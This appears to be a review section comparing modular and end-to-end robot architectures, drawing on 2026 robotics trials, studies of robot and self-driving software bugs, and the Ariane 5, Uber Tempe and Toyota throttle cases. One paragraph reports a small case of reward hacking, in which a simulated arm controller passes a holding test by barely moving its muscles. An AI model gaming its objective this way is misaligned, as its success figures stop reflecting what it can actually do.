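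*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs-as-Tools. A planner, a language model that can also interpret images, calls the robot model as a set of tools such as "reach", "grasp" and "pull". Each call names a tool and gives it a short instruction. While it works, the tool reports its progress as a number between 0 and 1, and the planner steps in if the number stops rising.

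In *LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a motion planner brings the gripper close to an object. A learned policy then takes over, using only the camera on the robot's wrist, with black rectangles covering everything irrelevant in the image. The system checks the result of each skill and retries any that fail.

*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) describes MPVI, a system that divides household tasks between a path planner, which drives the robot, and a vision-language-action model, which handles objects.

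*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps people without waiting for a request, for example by bringing the milk when somebody pours cereal. One model watches the person and decides what to do, and another carries out the movement.

| System | Test | Runs per system | Modular result | End-to-end result |
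|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VLAs-as-Tools | Real arm, 3 tasks | 60 | 58% | 17% |
| LiLo-VLA | Simulation, 21 tasks | 210 | 69% | 28% and 2% |
| MPVI | Simulation, 50 tasks | 500 | 17% | 8% |
| Breakfast helper | Real robot, 6 tasks | 60 | 68% | 38% and 27% |

The results are success rates, except in the MPVI row, which gives the average share of a task's goals that the robot achieved. Choe and colleagues report a 113% improvement, but the starting score was very low, and the robot still failed to achieve more than four-fifths of its goals.

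### Remembering the stage and changing the order

The largest gap between the modular system and the end-to-end model, π0.5, in the trial of VLAs-as-Tools came from a task in which the robot sees the same scene at different stages and has to act differently each time. The modular system succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and π0.5 in one. A delivery robot faces the same problem outside a lift, because the doors look identical on the way to the ward and on the way back. The modular system's planner keeps a record of completed steps, which π0.5 lacked. Designers could also add a memory to an end-to-end model, so this result supports keeping track of the mission more than modules in general.

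On tasks whose steps came in the order used in π0.5's training, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 78% of runs and π0.5 in 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues asked for the same steps in a new order, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 85% of runs and π0.5 in none, often because π0.5 carried out the old sequence. On tasks with 9 to 16 steps, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 44% of runs and π0.5 again in none.

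This suggests that task modules help most when the mission changes, and much less when it stays the same. If a hospital asks its robot to collect a signature before handing over the tray instead of after, a planner can call the two modules in the new order, but a policy trained on the whole errand may still hand over the tray first.

LiLo-VLA also had more information than the systems it was compared with. The simulator supplied it with each object's exact position and the part of the image the object occupied, while the other systems worked from ordinary camera images. The researchers gave the same positions to a version without the motion planner, and it failed every run, so the extra information can't explain the whole gap.

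MPVI's plan also prevented a mistake in the order of steps. In one task, the robot had to open a cabinet and put two candles inside. With the end-to-end model, the robot picked up both candles first, which left no gripper free to open the door.

### Retries

When Yang and colleagues removed LiLo-VLA's ability to retry, its average success rate fell from 69% to 8%. As with AEROS, retries accounted for much of the modular system's score. A fairer comparison would give the end-to-end model the same check after each step and the same ability to retry.

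A robot also has to detect a failure before it can retry. LiLo-VLA did this using exact positions from the simulator. On a real arm, it succeeded in 85% of 40 runs, though the researchers report no end-to-end result for those tasks. People judged whether each skill had worked in the real runs. A delivery robot on a night shift would have to judge that itself, and it could again mistake a shove for a success.

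### The cost of a bad hand-off

Lei and colleagues found that adding a planner can make a robot perform worse. The table shows how π0.5 performed on a set of long simulated tasks when they changed its training, how they used it, or both.

| Training | Without a planner | With a planner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 92.4% | 80.4% |
| Training on separate, labelled steps | 96.0% | 97.2% |

Adding the planner lowered the standard model's score by 12 points, probably because the model had learned whole tasks and had little practice in carrying out one step on request. Once the model had been trained on separate steps, adding the planner raised its score by 1.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model on separate steps. An engineer who puts an existing policy inside an *open door* module and connects it to a mission layer shouldn't expect the robot to improve without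 retraining the policy.

A hand-off also fails if the robot misjudges when a step is over. MPVI uses a vision-language model to decide this from camera images. When Choe and colleagues had it check every ten seconds, it sometimes mistook an object in view for one the robot had picked up. The robot then drove off with an empty gripper, and the later steps failed too. In the final design, the check runs only after the gripper or arm has just finished a movement.

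On 12 tasks, the final design achieved 29% of the goals on average, compared with 14% for the end-to-end model. The version that checked every ten seconds achieved about 15%, so one badly timed check removed nearly all the benefit of the modules. In a task about picking up rubbish, the final design achieved 90% of the goals, the end-to-end model 63%, and the version that checked every ten seconds 37%.

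LiLo-VLA addresses another part of the hand-off, the position in which a module starts. It deliberately starts each skill from slightly wrong positions during training. The policy trained this way coped with similar errors in testing, while a policy trained only from the ideal position did much worse. This is a practical way to meet Neary and colleagues' requirement that a module should work from all its entry conditions. A retrained *open door* that leaves the robot 30 centimetres closer to the wall will cause less trouble if *ride lift* has trained with errors of that size.

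A boundary between modules can worsen performance even when hand-offs are good. MPVI did better than the end-to-end model on 31 of the 50 tasks, equally well on 16 and worse on three. When loading a car, it achieved none of the goals, while the end-to-end model achieved 30%. Choe and colleagues think the path planner took control in situations that the learned model handled better, such as carrying objects through narrow doorways. Opponents of boundaries predict this kind of loss, which could affect delivery robots because they regularly carry objects through doorways.

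### One network or two

The modular systems in these trials had planners or other components that the end-to-end systems lacked, so part of their advantage may come from having more software and knowledge. Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, ran a more controlled test that compared one neural network with a pair of smaller ones. Each design had 69,900 adjustable numbers in total.

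The networks controlled two simulated arms with six muscles each, which became less accurate as they worked harder. The task was to move a hand to a target or hold it still while something pushed it. The researchers trained each design ten times under 16 combinations of noise and energy penalty. The pair of networks succeeded in 87.6% of trials and the single network in 68.9%, a difference that didn't come from size.

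These two networks differ greatly from the modules in the delivery robot. Both received the same information and could move every muscle. Nobody assigned reaching to one and holding to the other, and no written interface separated them. The result suggests that dividing a learned controller can improve its performance, but the experiment didn't test whether task modules or a mission layer would help, or whether engineers could repair one network without disturbing the other.

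The same experiment is relevant to the argument against modules that robustness comes from strong interconnection. If every part can respond to everything the others do, the parts can compensate when one of them malfunctions. For example, if the floor sensor in *ride lift* breaks, a policy that also uses the camera may still detect that the lift is full. A strict interface that passes on only the sensor's "full" or "empty" reading would prevent this.

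Li and colleagues varied how closely the two networks were connected. In some versions, each network received the other's signals immediately, and in others after a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds. They also ran a harder test in which one arm had to reach while the other held still.

| Controller | One active arm | Both arms active |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single network | 68.9% | 48.0% |
| Two networks, no link | 87.6% | 78.4% |
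| Two networks, immediate link | 77.5% | 66.2% |
| Two networks, delayed link | 88.8% | 83.5% |

With one active arm, the delayed link made the movements more accurate but hardly changed the success rate. With both arms active, it also raised the success rate. The interconnection argument is therefore partly right, because the networks gained from sharing information. But they were less successful with the immediate link than with no link, which fits Perrow's case for slack between parts. The researchers suggest that a delay may stop each network from depending too heavily on the other's current state, but they didn't test this.

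All of this took place in one simulator with one family of movements. The success rates also come from tests with noise and pushes, but the interconnection argument is most plausible when a part breaks.

### Finding the module at fault

A modular robot's failures can be easier to trace. The modular method in the six homes failed six times, and Gervet and colleagues traced five of those failures to the depth sensor. Sometimes the robot approached a door at an angle, and noise in the sensor's readings made the doorway look blocked on the map. Mirrors and television screens also caused errors in the readings. Knowing these causes, engineers could improve the sensor or clean up the map without changing the exploration policy.

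For the end-to-end policy, the researchers could describe the robot's failures but couldn't trace them to a part that an engineer could replace. The robot often saw the right object but failed to stop beside it, or kept going back to places it had already searched.

Tracing failures in a simulator can lead engineers to the wrong module. The modular method failed in 18.6% of simulated runs. More than half of those failures came from misidentified objects, and many of the others came from errors in the digital models of the homes. In the real homes, misidentified objects caused no failures, so a team that relied on the simulator would have spent its time improving a vision module that already worked.

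Another way to find the weak module is to replace one module with a perfect version and measure how much the robot improves. When Choe and colleagues gave MPVI the exact position of every object, its score on the 12 tasks rose by 17%. Errors in locating objects were therefore a fairly small part of its problems, except in a large outdoor task that involved hiding Easter eggs.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GEOMIND*, made a similar comparison in a simulated test of spatial understanding. A robot arm has to pick out a block by its place in a row, for example, or keep track of one block while identical ones move around. A scripted controller that was given the correct target succeeded in 99.3% of runs on the basic tasks. Six end-to-end policies averaged between 11.3% and 26.4%, although none had trained on these tasks. The arm could clearly make the required movements, so the challenge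 was to work out what to move and where to put it, and then do it.

The benchmark also included two modular agents, CoPa and MOKA. Wang and colleagues report consistent weaknesses in spatial understanding across the different kinds of agent. Separate modules can make it clear that a robot chose the wrong block, but they don't give it the spatial understanding it needs to choose correctly.

Both methods work best when a single module causes the failure. Engineers could solve the problem of the outstretched arm by making *ride lift* handle any arm position or by making *open door* always fold the arm, so they would still have to decide which module to change.

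### The case for one trainable policy

Some researchers object that a modular robot cannot learn as a whole. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, point out that these systems split the path from camera to movement between a general model, a planner and a controller, so engineers can't train the complete path on recordings of successful movements. If a gripper keeps closing a centimetre before it reaches a handle, training a single policy on better examples could adjust how it sees the handle and how it moves at the same time, but engineers working on a modular robot would first have to decide which part to correct.

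Yi and colleagues use a general vision-language model as the policy. Their software draws the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's image and supplies the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The model outputs its next movement as text, giving a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation in degrees and a gripper setting.

Without any robot training, the general model averaged 79% across six simple tasks on a real arm. π0.5, which the researchers trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, averaged 44% with ten demonstrations per task, 76% with 30 and 97% with 50. On harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg, the general model mostly failed without robot training and needed robot data too.

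This policy still relies on separate, ordinary code to convert the model's text into joint movements, much as the motor functions *drive*, *turn* and *grip* would. Engineers can read every command and could reject one that would move the arm too far, but they can't tell from the command why the model produced it. Training the model to open doors might also change how the robot hands over trays.

### Learning in one part of the robot

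The tools in VLAs-as-Tools share one large model, and each has a small set of its own parameters. Engineers can add a tool by training only its parameters and freezing everything else. Lei and colleagues report that this preserves earlier skills far better than retraining the whole model on one skill after another. This supports the claim that learning can stay inside its module, at least while the robot is carrying out that module's task.

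The breakfast helper, by contrast, learns only through changes to a written memory, and its neural networks stay fixed during use. The memory lists the phases of a person's routine, the help to offer in each phase and the events that lead from one phase to the next. Every night, a language model uses the day's video to revise the list. Over five days, the delay before the robot chose the right kind of help fell from about five seconds to one.

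Lee and colleagues then switched to a routine in which the person took vitamins instead of eating cereal. On the first day, the robot with the old memory chose the right help less often than a robot with no memory. After one nightly revision, it caught up with a robot that had learned only the new routine.

The old memory was a small, readable file, and the robot's movement skills hadn't changed. The memory still made the robot worse at choosing what to do, because it controlled when those skills ran. Restricting learning to one part of a robot therefore doesn't restrict its effects to that part. The risk is greatest near the top level, where one change can affect the whole errand.

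### Task success and unforeseen behaviour

Nearly all these results are task success rates, which do not measure how often a robot does something unforeseen or how much harm it does. Suppose one hospital delivery robot completes 90 of 100 errands and stops to call for help on the other ten, while another completes 97 but knocks a door into somebody during one of them. The hospital would be right to prefer the first robot despite its lower success rate.

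The scoring in the six homes had the same limitation, because a run with 19 collisions could still count as a success.

A few measurements come closer to capturing unforeseen behaviour, which the success rate on the six tasks does not measure. The breakfast helper sometimes acted when the person had only briefly handled an object and didn't want help. Its memory made it better at offering help, but it recognised moments that needed no action less often than more cautious systems without a memory.

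Lei and colleagues also tested whether a tool would follow the planner's instruction when the scene suggested a different task. They kept familiar scenes but changed the goal, for example by naming a different object. With standard training, π0.5 pursued the old goal in about 60% of runs. After the full training for VLAs-as-Tools, it did so in about 45%. The researchers designed these tests to provoke the error, so it should be less common in normal use. But a mission layer can't make a robot predictable if the modules below it carry out a different task from the one requested.

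The experiment with two arms produced a small case of reward hacking. The single network's success rate fell at moderate noise levels but rose again at the highest. Muscles produced more noise when they worked harder, so the network could often pass the holding test by barely using them. When Li and colleagues pushed the arm more strongly, much of the apparent recovery disappeared. The two unlinked networks also shifted towards low effort, so dividing the controller didn't remove the incentive.

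The trials on real robots are also too small to measure rare harm. Most tested each system in 60 runs or fewer. Even 60 runs without an injury can't rule out an injury rate of about 5% per run. At 50 deliveries a day, that rate would mean two or three injuries daily.

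## Bug records and accident reports from robots and other machines

A trial of 60 runs will usually miss a rare failure. Bug records and accident reports describe failures that have already happened, including rare ones, and often trace them to a line of code or a missing test.

### Bugs between ROS components

ROS developers call a robot's separate programs nodes. One node might read the laser scanner, another work out the robot's position and a third plan its path.

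Chen and colleagues searched ten widely used ROS projects for interaction bugs, including faults between the software and the hardware and faults in how the robot responds to its surroundings. Using a keyword search and a manual check, they identified 364 interaction bugs among 1,402 closed reports labelled as bugs, or about a quarter. The true share could be higher, because the keywords may have missed some and the researchers left out any bug without a published repair. They then analysed a random third of the 364, or 121 bugs.

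| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---:|
| Wrong connections between nodes, such as mismatched channel names | 23 |
| Messages with missing, badly formatted or misread data | 17 |
| Events handled in an unsafe order or at the wrong time | 12 |
| Mistakes in scheduling the code that handles messages | 11 |
| Other faults between software components | 20 |
| Faults between software and hardware | 18 |
| Faults in responding to the surroundings | 20 |

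Many repairs were routine. The researchers described 22 repair patterns, which covered 73 of the 121 bugs. For example, developers fixed all eight bugs involving mismatched names by correcting the names. The other 48 bugs each needed their own solution.

The reports contained enough detail to establish the effects of 86 bugs. The most common effect was a software crash, which 27 bugs caused. Another 11 stopped a robot from starting a task, and four made it plan a path straight through an obstacle. Seven stopped it from ending an action properly. In one of these, an unhandled error left the robot following its last speed command, so it kept moving. In the delivery robot, *drive* could prevent this by stopping the wheels whenever half a second passes without a new command.

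### A crash caused by a new map

One of the crashes occurred in Navigation2, a ROS navigation package. The node that works out the robot's position compares laser scans with a stored map. In the delivery robot, the same bug could appear when the robot leaves the lift and needs the map of a new floor:

1. The node receives the map of the third floor.
2. It deletes the map of the ground floor from memory.
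3. A laser scan arrives at that moment, and the node starts to process it in parallel.
4. The code for the scan looks for the old map, which is no longer there, and the node crashes.

The map and the scan are both correct, and the node can handle either one on its own, so a test that sends only maps or only scans will pass. Even a test that sends both may pass thousands of times if the scans never arrive at the wrong moment.

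Suppose the dangerous moment lasts a thousandth of a second and the scanner sends ten scans per second. Each map change then has a 1% chance of crashing the node. A tester would need about 300 map changes for a 95% chance of seeing the crash, but on a robot that takes the lift 50 times a day, the node would crash every two days on average.

Developers fixed seven of the 12 timing bugs by adding synchronisation. For example, a lock could make the scan wait until the new map is ready.

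### How much of this comes from modularity

Chen and colleagues conclude that a modular architecture makes communication inside a robot harder to manage, particularly configuration and synchronisation. Their evidence is convincing for configuration. If a programmer misspells a function name in an ordinary compiled program, the program normally fails to compile, but if a ROS channel name is misspelled, both nodes still start as usual. Some of the 23 connection faults could therefore occur only because the nodes were separate programs. The tool ROSDiscover can find channels that have only a sender or only a listener.

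The evidence is weaker for synchronisation. The map bug needed two pieces of code that ran at the same time and shared memory, which can also happen in a monolith. Here, both pieces were inside one node.

Most of the 20 faults in responding to the surroundings also have little to do with module boundaries. In one, the developers had left the shapes of obstacles out of the collision check. Another came from a mistake in a behaviour tree. The robot was supposed to recalculate its path once a second, but when an obstacle blocked the way, it took a long time to find a new route. Biggar and colleagues proved that engineers can safely replace a branch of a behaviour tree with an equivalent one, but this doesn't help if the original tree is wrong.

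### Bugs in robots that use AI models

*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers robots that use learned models to perceive, decide and move. The researchers collected 885 bugs from 80 projects whose software can run on real robots, and assigned each bug to a module.

| Module | Bugs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulation | 230 | 26% |
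| Learning | 139 | 16% |
| Grasping | 115 | 13% |
| Configuration | 75 | 8% |
| Sensors | 69 | 8% |
| Reasoning | 45 | 5% |
| Interfaces | 30 | 3% |
| Carrying out movements | 29 | 3% |
| All others | 153 | 17% |

Bugs in the simulator can affect a robot delivering medicines, even though the simulator isn't running at the time. If simulated doors swing too easily, *open door* may pass every test and then fail on real doors.

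Only 118 of the 885 bugs, or 13%, had causes specific to AI robots, such as a faulty model or training dataset. The others came from ordinary mistakes, most commonly giving a variable the wrong value (174 bugs), omitting or misusing access checks (165) and calling other software incorrectly (124). Even in the learning module, only 28 of the 139 bugs had causes specific to AI robots.

An ordinary mistake can look like a fault in the AI. Wrong values led to 28 cases of unreliable output from an AI model, 27 cases of abnormal movement and 16 conflicts or collisions. If *open door* starts to push harder, engineers should therefore check the numbers that other code passes to its policy before they retrain it. Bounded learning would not prevent this kind of bug, because the error is outside the learned policy.

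These records partly support the claim that modules make repair easier. About half of the abnormal movements came from the grasping module, and Liao and colleagues suggest that engineers can use such patterns to decide where to look first. But this approach may work less well for the bugs specific to AI robots. In 47 of those 118 bugs, several causes combined to produce one symptom, and in another 32, one cause produced several symptoms.

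### Bugs in self-driving cars

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) analysed 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for self-driving cars. Both have separate modules for detecting objects, locating the car, predicting how other road users will move, planning a path and controlling the car.

The planning modules had 135 bugs, more than any other part. Of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, 90 affected planning. Across all the bugs, the two most common causes were incorrect algorithms (139 bugs) and incorrect configuration (136). Fixing an incorrect algorithm meant changing 104 lines on average.

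Only five of the 499 bugs (1%) came from misuse of an interface between the system's own components, whereas Chen and colleagues classed a quarter of bugs as interaction bugs. The figures probably differ mainly because the two teams sorted bugs differently. Garcia and colleagues classified each bug by the mistake in the code, while Chen and colleagues asked whether it arose in an exchange between parts. If a node sends a message with one field left blank, Garcia and colleagues could record a wrong assignment, while Chen and colleagues would record an interaction bug.

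Bugs classed as configuration errors can also come from dependencies between components. Many of Autoware's build errors came from changes in software it relied on, such as new versions of ROS, but the researchers did not count these as interface bugs. So we can't tell from either study what share of all robot bugs comes from module boundaries.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works with many models of car. About 31% of the bugs concerned the interface with different cars, and 26% concerned planning and control. A delivery robot that has to work with many makes of lift could have similar bugs at its interface with the lifts, even if its own modules fit together well.

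Bug counts also depend on what developers look for. Apollo's records contained 100 bugs that affected driving and Autoware's contained 40, but Garcia and colleagues warn that Apollo's developers may have concentrated on finding such bugs. The records are also little help in judging how dangerous the bugs were, because only five had an explicit security or safety label, although the researchers thought that many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical.

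### The missing comparison

A modular robot's bug record can't show whether a monolithic version would have had fewer bugs. Suppose a modular delivery robot has 30 bugs in its first year, 20 of them between modules. Its record would make the module boundaries look like the main problem. A monolithic version would have no boundary bugs, but it might have had 50 bugs in total, or only 15. The modular robot's record would be the same in either case, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide which version to buy.

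The ROS and car studies can't show whether a monolithic system would have failed less often, because all ten ROS projects were modular, and so were Apollo and Autoware. Their records are still useful for finding out how faults arise. For example, an engineer who has read about the map bug knows to send maps and scans at the same time during testing.

Adding monoliths to the same databases wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison with modular systems. Chen and colleagues excluded bugs without a published repair, and Liao and colleagues kept only those that they could reproduce or that came with a clear recording. If an end-to-end policy drove into a door once in 500 runs, there would be no faulty line of code to correct and nobody could reproduce the failure on demand, so neither study would be likely to include it. A company that replaced ten modules with one policy could therefore record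 fewer bugs even if its robots hit doors more often.

Collisions and emergency stops per 1,000 deliveries would be a fairer measure. A robot company about to switch to an end-to-end policy could record them the same way before and after the change, and keep some robots on the old software for comparison.

### Reused code and missing tests

García, Strüber and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that studied cars, surveyed 156 robot developers for *Robotics Software Engineering*. They also interviewed 18 people from industry, some of whom had answered the survey. Only 6% of the people they invited answered the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

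Robot developers reuse code more often than they reuse tests. About 82% of survey respondents reused source code "always" or "very often", compared with 73% for whole components and 28% for test cases. When they decided against reusing something, 78% gave technical reasons, such as incompatible interfaces or missing functions, and 47% cited a lack of documentation.

The survey also asked how developers made sure that components would work together. The most common answer was their team's experience (72%), while 43% relied on clearly defined interfaces and 26% on following a precise architecture. In many robots, then, the rules for combining components that a modular design depends on may exist only in somebody's memory. If the engineer who knows that *ride lift* needs a folded arm leaves the company, the next person to edit *open door* may have no way to find out.

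Testing partly made up for this. About 65% of respondents regularly tested components together, and 56% regularly tested them alone. Only 6% regularly used formal methods, the mathematical techniques used in proofs about robot software. One interviewee estimated that an application with two days of work on the task itself might need eight more to handle all the ways it could fail.

### Ariane 5 and a module from an older rocket

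The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The failure began in a software module that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4 (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The module was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer.

One function in the module aligned the system before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running briefly after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, apparently because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

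Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The software tried to store a number related to that speed as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, but the number had become too large. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, because they believed those numbers could never become large enough to matter.

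The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The engineers who wrote it had assumed the cause would be a random hardware failure and that a backup unit would take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way. The main computer then treated an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

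Ariane 5's flight path was outside the module's entry conditions, to use Neary and colleagues' term for learned modules, but nobody had written those conditions down. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the module's specification, so the supplier was not required to test for it. Later system tests simulated complete flights, but with a software simulation of the inertial reference system instead of the real one. According to the Board, a ground test that fed realistic flight signals to the real unit would have exposed the fault.

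The code that failed on Ariane 5 was essentially the code that had worked on Ariane 4, and only its inputs were new. Learning played no part in this accident, but a learning robot could fail in the same way. If a retrained *open door* started to leave the robot closer to the wall, *ride lift* would receive new inputs even though its own code had not changed.

The accident is weak evidence against modular design as such. The European Space Agency noted in its press release on the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), that the Board's recommendations did not implicate the system's architecture. The agency planned to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, keep the processor running after an error, and use real equipment in system tests wherever possible. It also planned to make tests of single units, rocket stages and the whole system overlap. New software for Ariane 5 might have avoided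 this fault, but it could also have reintroduced faults that Ariane 4's flights had exposed and engineers had fixed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

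| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

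Every time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her past positions, which it needed to work out which way she was moving. Suppose somebody is five metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. From one second of past positions, the software could predict that the person will reach the lane in about 3.6 seconds, but from the latest position alone it can't tell whether the person is moving.

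The software also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard after a false alarm. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the software started to slow the car gradually and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever the car drove itself.

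A test of the classifier alone might not have revealed the problem, because the change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" made the classification more accurate. The problem arose at the prediction stage, where the software treated the reclassified object as a new one. Uber later changed the software so that an object kept its history after being reclassified.

The interface was part of the explanation, but the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

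The crash also shows an advantage of modular software. The car's software produced a separate classification and predicted path at each moment, so investigators could work out how the classifications had affected the predicted paths. An end-to-end policy might not have lost track of Herzberg in this way, but if it had hit her for another reason, investigators might have had only the sensor data and the steering and braking commands.

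### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

In the late 2000s, many Toyota owners reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. The US road safety regulator also asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle could be at fault.

NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the high-speed incidents. But they said they could not rule one out, because the system was too complex for them to prove that it could never cause unintended acceleration.

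In 2013, a jury in Oklahoma heard a lawsuit over a crash that injured the driver of a 2005 Toyota Camry and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined the source code, testified for the plaintiffs that it had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can read or change. By Stevens and colleagues' path count, errors could travel along 900,000 paths between even ten modules that shared 10,000 variables. Barr also said the function that calculated the throttle angle was too complex to maintain safely.

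His most serious criticism was of one software task that controlled the throttle and also ran some of the checks that should have caught a throttle fault. He testified that one corrupted bit in memory could stop this task, which might leave the throttle open and disable those checks. Kim and colleagues give the same reason for keeping a robot's guardrail separate from the models it checks. In the delivery robot, the code that limits the force on a door should keep working when *open door* crashes.

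The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in damages. The two sides settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash.

NASA and Barr disagreed less than the verdict might suggest. NASA looked for a fault that would explain the incidents and did not find one. Barr argued that the program's structure made such faults possible and hard to rule out. He also said NASA had wrongly believed that the car's memory was protected against corrupted bits. Nobody had a recording of the task failing during the crash, so the jury had to judge what had probably happened.

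On modularity, the dispute supports at most the conclusion that tangled code makes it harder to show that a machine is safe. It isn't evidence of how often such code causes accidents. To find that out, investigators would have needed to compare acceleration incidents per million miles in cars with the same pedals and floor mats but different throttle software.
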